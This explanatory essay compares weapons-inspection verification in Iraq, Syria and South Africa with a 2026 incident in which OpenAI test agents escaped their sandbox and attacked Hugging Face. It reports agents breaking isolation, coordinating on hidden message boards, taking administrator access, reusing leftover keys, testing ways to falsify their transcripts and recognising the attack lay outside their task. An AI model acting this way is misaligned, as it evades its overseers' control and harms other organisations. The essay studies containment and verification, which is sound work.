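The doubters were therefore right that Assad had hidden weapons, although the quantities reported so far are small. American troops found far more old chemical munitions in Iraq, but those were mostly left over from the war with Iran. The weapons found in Syria included the types its forces had fired at civilians, and they were at sites it had not declared. Declaring the rockets in 2013 would have come close to admitting responsibility for Ghouta, which may be one reason Assad left them out.

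### The three cases side by side

| | South Africa (nuclear) | Iraq (all programmes) | Syria (chemical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did weapons remain? | No sign of any | No stockpile, but about 5,000 old chemical munitions | Yes, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets |
| Did others believe the inspectors? | Yes, most governments did | Washington and London discounted their empty searches in 2003 | Western governments did; Assad and Russia disputed their findings |
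| Records | Kept for the uranium, mostly destroyed for the bombs | Extensive for production, very poor for destruction | Assad's government hid or destroyed many; the new one has handed over more than 100,000 documents |
| Access | Every site requested, with two subjects closed | Obstructed until 1998; prompt in 2002–2003, but few private interviews | Restricted under Assad, broad since 2025 |
| Change of policy or government | New policy from 1989, new government in 1994 | New government only after the invasion | New government from December 2024 |

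South Africa also destroyed its weapons without witnesses, so secret destruction alone did not make Iraq's account impossible to verify. But South Africa still had the uranium, which inspectors could weigh. Iraq could not have shown them the anthrax it had poured away, even if it had been completely open.

Lost records can also prevent a government that wants to tell inspectors everything from knowing what its predecessor hid. Syria's present government wants to complete the declaration and has arrested 18 suspects, including senior officers, over past chemical attacks. Its foreign minister, Asaad Al-Shaibani, said in October 2026 that land mines, damaged sites and missing records were still obstacles, and that establishing the full scope of the programme would take more work.

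## Claiming that escaped AI agents are all gone

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies then had to find out what the agents had done and make sure the activity had stopped.

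The incident is not a confirmed case of AI agents sustaining themselves outside their developer's control. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on other organisations' computers, but the report's account of the intrusion does not describe a copy of either model running there. The test they were taking measured hacking skill, so it is weak evidence about whether such models could copy themselves and keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) treated populations of self-copying agents as a scenario to prepare for.

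If that scenario happened, someone would eventually have to say whether any copies were left. The comparisons with Iraq below are inferences from the AI sources and the Iraq records; none of the AI sources makes them.

### Matching two sets of records

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit flaws in software. On 8 July some of them used a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

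Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that three days later the company knew an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model had powered the agents. OpenAI had the agents but did not know they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection after an alert on 19 July about something else. Its staff had preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and among them they found Hugging Face credentials, the digital keys to accounts and systems. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

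Hugging Face was also lucky to retrieve some of the agents' logs, while stopping the attack, from an outside computer they had used as a base. It matched these with records from its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". In its first statement, Hugging Face had described more than 17,000 events as the "full" log. The later wording is better because the agents may have taken actions that were never recorded.

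### Estimating what the records missed

OpenAI also let outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

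The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the collection captured only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

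Nobody could make an estimate like this for Iraq's anthrax, because there was no list of batches to sample. Even with a list, a sample of 100 leaves room for error. In a hypothetical case where investigators traced all 100 messages, a true gap of 3 per cent, or 2,100 of the 70,000 messages, would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The sample also came only from the message board, so the investigators could not use it to detect activity elsewhere. Agents had exchanged files through other services too. The investigators thought these services carried a small minority of the communication, but they based this on scans of the transcripts they already had.

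The sources report several things that nobody found, and each finding has its own limit.

| What nobody found | Who looked | Why the finding is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with Hugging Face's public models and datasets | Hugging Face | It reported this three days after the attack ended, while it was still assessing the effect on customers' data |
| Any other OpenAI task running a software image that agents had secretly replaced | OpenAI | It rests on OpenAI's own records |
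| Agents successfully deleting or changing messages | Wijk and colleagues | Agents had administrator rights by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| Large or subtle falsification of transcripts | Wijk and colleagues | About 7 per cent of transcripts contained small, obvious tests of falsification, and a complete success might have left no sign |
| Signs of the first break-in in two public repositories the agents had used | HiddenLayer | Hugging Face had already established from other evidence how the break-in happened |

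The last finding is a rare case in which outsiders could check an empty search against the truth. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, lists 544 objects that the agents had left in the two repositories. HiddenLayer retrieved 510, a significant part of which was encrypted and unreadable. The material covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. HiddenLayer said it missed the first break-in because of where it was looking, and that missing it did not mean it had not happened.

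The outside investigation did not check whether OpenAI had removed everything. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, which excluded the clean-up and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its understanding of what the models had done. OpenAI therefore had some outside support for its account of events before the shutdown, but much less for its claim that it had shut the models down.

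### Starting again too soon

OpenAI had already cleaned up once. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on its package server since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July with a fresh server.

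By the next day agents had set up new message boards and reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI noted that these agents had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Replacing the server had removed the old messages, but a model that had learned to use such a board could build another even if no agent had survived the first clean-up.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A claim that escaped agents are "all gone" would therefore have to cover the keys and tools they leave behind as well as the agents themselves.

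The second clean-up was much larger. On 20 July OpenAI's staff ended six processes the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They then rebuilt the compromised systems and removed the package server from the research environment. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family.

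The late discovery resembles the inspectors' discovery of empty rocket warheads in an Iraqi storehouse in January 2003. OpenAI owned the computers, employed the staff who had created the versions and had every reason to find them all, yet it had missed one when it first reported that they were shut down. A distrusted government that made the same mistake would have struggled to convince anyone that it was unintentional.

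### What one paper proposes

Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an incident into two steps. Containment stops a system from acting freely by cutting it off from the computers, networks or electricity it needs. Neutralisation then removes the system. If responders lift containment before they finish neutralising the threat, he argues, they essentially "reset the clock" to the conditions before containment. OpenAI's experience between 5 and 8 July is a mild example of this, although he wrote before it happened.

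He expects the second step to be easier after an accident, when systems have interacted badly, than when an AI is working against its operators. After an accident, it might be enough to switch off whatever allowed the agents to coordinate. The July incident suggests this fix may not last, because new agents rebuilt their means of communication within a day or so. He also recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

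He does not explain how they would verify this, because he leaves detection and verification outside the scope of the paper. The omission matters most when an AI resists control, since he would keep each emergency measure in place until verification was complete. Resolution 687 had a similar weakness, since it set no standard of proof for Iraq's disarmament.

Gruetzemacher says that keeping some or all of the containment in place indefinitely would be sure to neutralise the threat, and that replacing the affected computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence. Both would be extremely expensive if the system had spread widely, and he thinks governments would be unlikely to choose either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. He warns that a contained system would probably give no sign of itself, so people would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything.

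The mathematics of empty searches supports the warning. If responders would hear nothing whether or not a copy survived, waiting has zero probability of detecting one, so a year of quiet is no better evidence than a day. To learn anything, they would have to inspect the machines or do something that a surviving copy would probably react to.

Replacement is practical after a small incident. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines, and Hugging Face replaced credentials beyond those it knew the agents had touched. A company that rebuilds a server does not have to prove that the old one was clean. The IAEA got a similar benefit from demolishing Iraq's nuclear buildings, because nobody could restart a demolished plant. Neither method helps with a site or computer that nobody has identified.

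Gruetzemacher also discusses a proposal by Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, to use a second AI to hunt down an escaped one. He notes that the second AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Its operators would also have to decide how much to trust its report that nothing was left.

### Who makes the declaration

Iraq's government declared its weapons, UN inspectors checked the declarations, and the Security Council judged whether Iraq had complied. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated its own agents, decided what to shut down and set the conditions for starting again. Hugging Face could report independently on its own systems, but the sources describe no outside body whose approval OpenAI needed before resuming work.

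OpenAI did apply a burden of proof to itself. After 20 July it kept ExploitGym switched off and did not let even lower-risk hacking tests restart automatically. Staff had to review each use separately. This is a sensible rule for a company that can wait, but OpenAI chose it and could drop it.

OpenAI was more credible than Iraq partly because it had disclosed the connection itself. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public the next day. It later corrected its account, for example by adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew and what changed. Iraq, caught in the cheater's dilemma, lost credibility with each correction.

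A company could fall into the same dilemma if it expected severe punishment for every new discovery. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. Unlike UNSCOM, which had a right of access even when Iraq refused to let it in, investigators who need a company's permission have to consider whether it will invite them back.

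Trust would also depend on which country the system came from. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company: "This would be an international crisis." The logs could be just as complete, but American officials would have much less reason to assume that the company had handed over all of them.

### The number to start from

Inspectors could account for 817 of Iraq's 819 Scuds because the Soviet Union had supplied a known number. A developer has a similar advantage while its agents run on its own computers, because it started them and can list them. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for the July tests, and the investigators could narrow these to the roughly 1,200 that used the main message board.

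Nobody would have such a list for copies that an escaped system had made on other people's machines. Investigators might estimate how many copies the available hardware could have run, much as UNSCOM estimated how much anthrax Iraq's equipment could have made. That figure would be an upper limit, but people could misread it, as they did UNSCOM's estimate, as the number of copies that must be hidden.

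Copies are also harder to tell apart than missiles. Scud engines had serial numbers, so wreckage could show which missiles Iraq had destroyed. Nothing distinguishes two exact copies of a model, and deleting one does not show whether another exists. However, investigators who have the original can recognise an exact copy when they find it, much as laboratories identified the strain in Iraq's anthrax bombs.

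The target is also harder to reach. Accounting for 99 per cent of a weapons stock would be a great success for disarmament, but finding 99 per cent of 1,000 copies of an agent would leave ten. If each copy independently had a 99 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). For an even chance of finding them all, each copy's chance of being found would have to be about 99.93 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since copies on similar machines might be found or missed together.

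### Regrowth, traces and decay

A few leftover shells could not restore Iraq's arsenal, and the IAEA could refer to amounts of nuclear material that had "practical significance". But a single working copy of an AI agent that can copy itself may be significant. If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become 1,024 in ten weeks. The closest Iraqi parallel is the opened vials of bacteria, because bacteria can also multiply.

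The parallel exaggerates the danger in one way. A stored copy of an agent does nothing until it runs, and running a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware. A growing population of agents would need more hardware, electricity and network connections. In this respect, searching for them is closer to inspecting Iraq's nuclear programme, where inspectors could look for large plants.

Large data centres are like Iraq's large factories, which UNMOVIC thought would be easy to find but could be passed off as civilian. A data centre would look much the same to an inspector whatever its computers were running. Small groups of machines would be harder to find, as mobile laboratories were. For his less drastic containment measures, Gruetzemacher also assumes that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and he says that responders must check this assumption when an AI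 is resisting them. A search for hardware can therefore rule out a large active population more reliably than a single copy, just as UNMOVIC's searches were better at ruling out large programmes than small ones.

Computers leave far more records than the Iraqi crews who destroyed the weapons did. The July agents left traces with OpenAI, with Hugging Face, on an outside computer and in public repositories, where a company with no part in the incident could collect them. Anyone falsifying the whole account would have had to alter records held by several organisations. This is the AI investigators' greatest advantage over UNSCOM, which often had to check Iraq's account against other Iraqi accounts.

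The advantage applies mainly to what the agents did. Deleting a copy may leave only a line in a log, with no physical remains like the base plates at Al Azzizziyah to dig up later. Even good records did not explain why a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues thought something outside the agents had probably ended them, but did not know what.

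Time would also help less than it did in Iraq, where botulinum toxin lost its strength within years. A file does not decay if somebody maintains the disk, though the access a system depends on may expire. HiddenLayer found that the agents had left behind a stolen cloud credential that expired within hours and a database credential that would work until somebody changed it. After Hugging Face revoked its credentials, some of the remaining agents recorded that their access had failed. Responders can therefore make an escaped system less useful, without finding it, by changing every key it might hold.

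### Whether to believe the AI

Iraqi scientists' denials were weak evidence while Saddam ruled, because they might have said the same thing if there had been weapons. An AI system's denials could be weak evidence for the same reason. If investigators ask a captured copy whether other copies exist, its "no" is evidence only to the extent that it would have answered differently if there were others.

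The agents' written reasoning in the transcripts is more useful than their answers to questions, as Saddam's recorded meetings were more useful than Iraq's declarations. Investigators learned from it that agents had recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. But the agents also wrote that they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, whereas Saddam's recordings are persuasive partly because the speakers did not expect inspectors to hear them.

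Even with all this material, the sources disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. HiddenLayer pointed out that the agents' tools went far beyond what either aim required, and that no one could tell them from the tools of an intruder with broader aims by looking at the files alone. The disagreement affects how hard people would look, because an investigator who thought the aim was narrow would expect little to remain once the test was over.

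The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they caught late, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but said they were not confident that they would have. Iraq's inspectors never had to rely on members of the suspected programme to read the evidence. Hugging Face reduced this problem by analysing the attack data with another developer's model, though it did so because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the data.

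An honest copy could also be wrong. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up another board hours earlier. Agents spent days trying to get around a check on their transcripts that OpenAI had never put in place. Iraq's negotiators in 2003 may also have been sincerely wrong about the anthrax.
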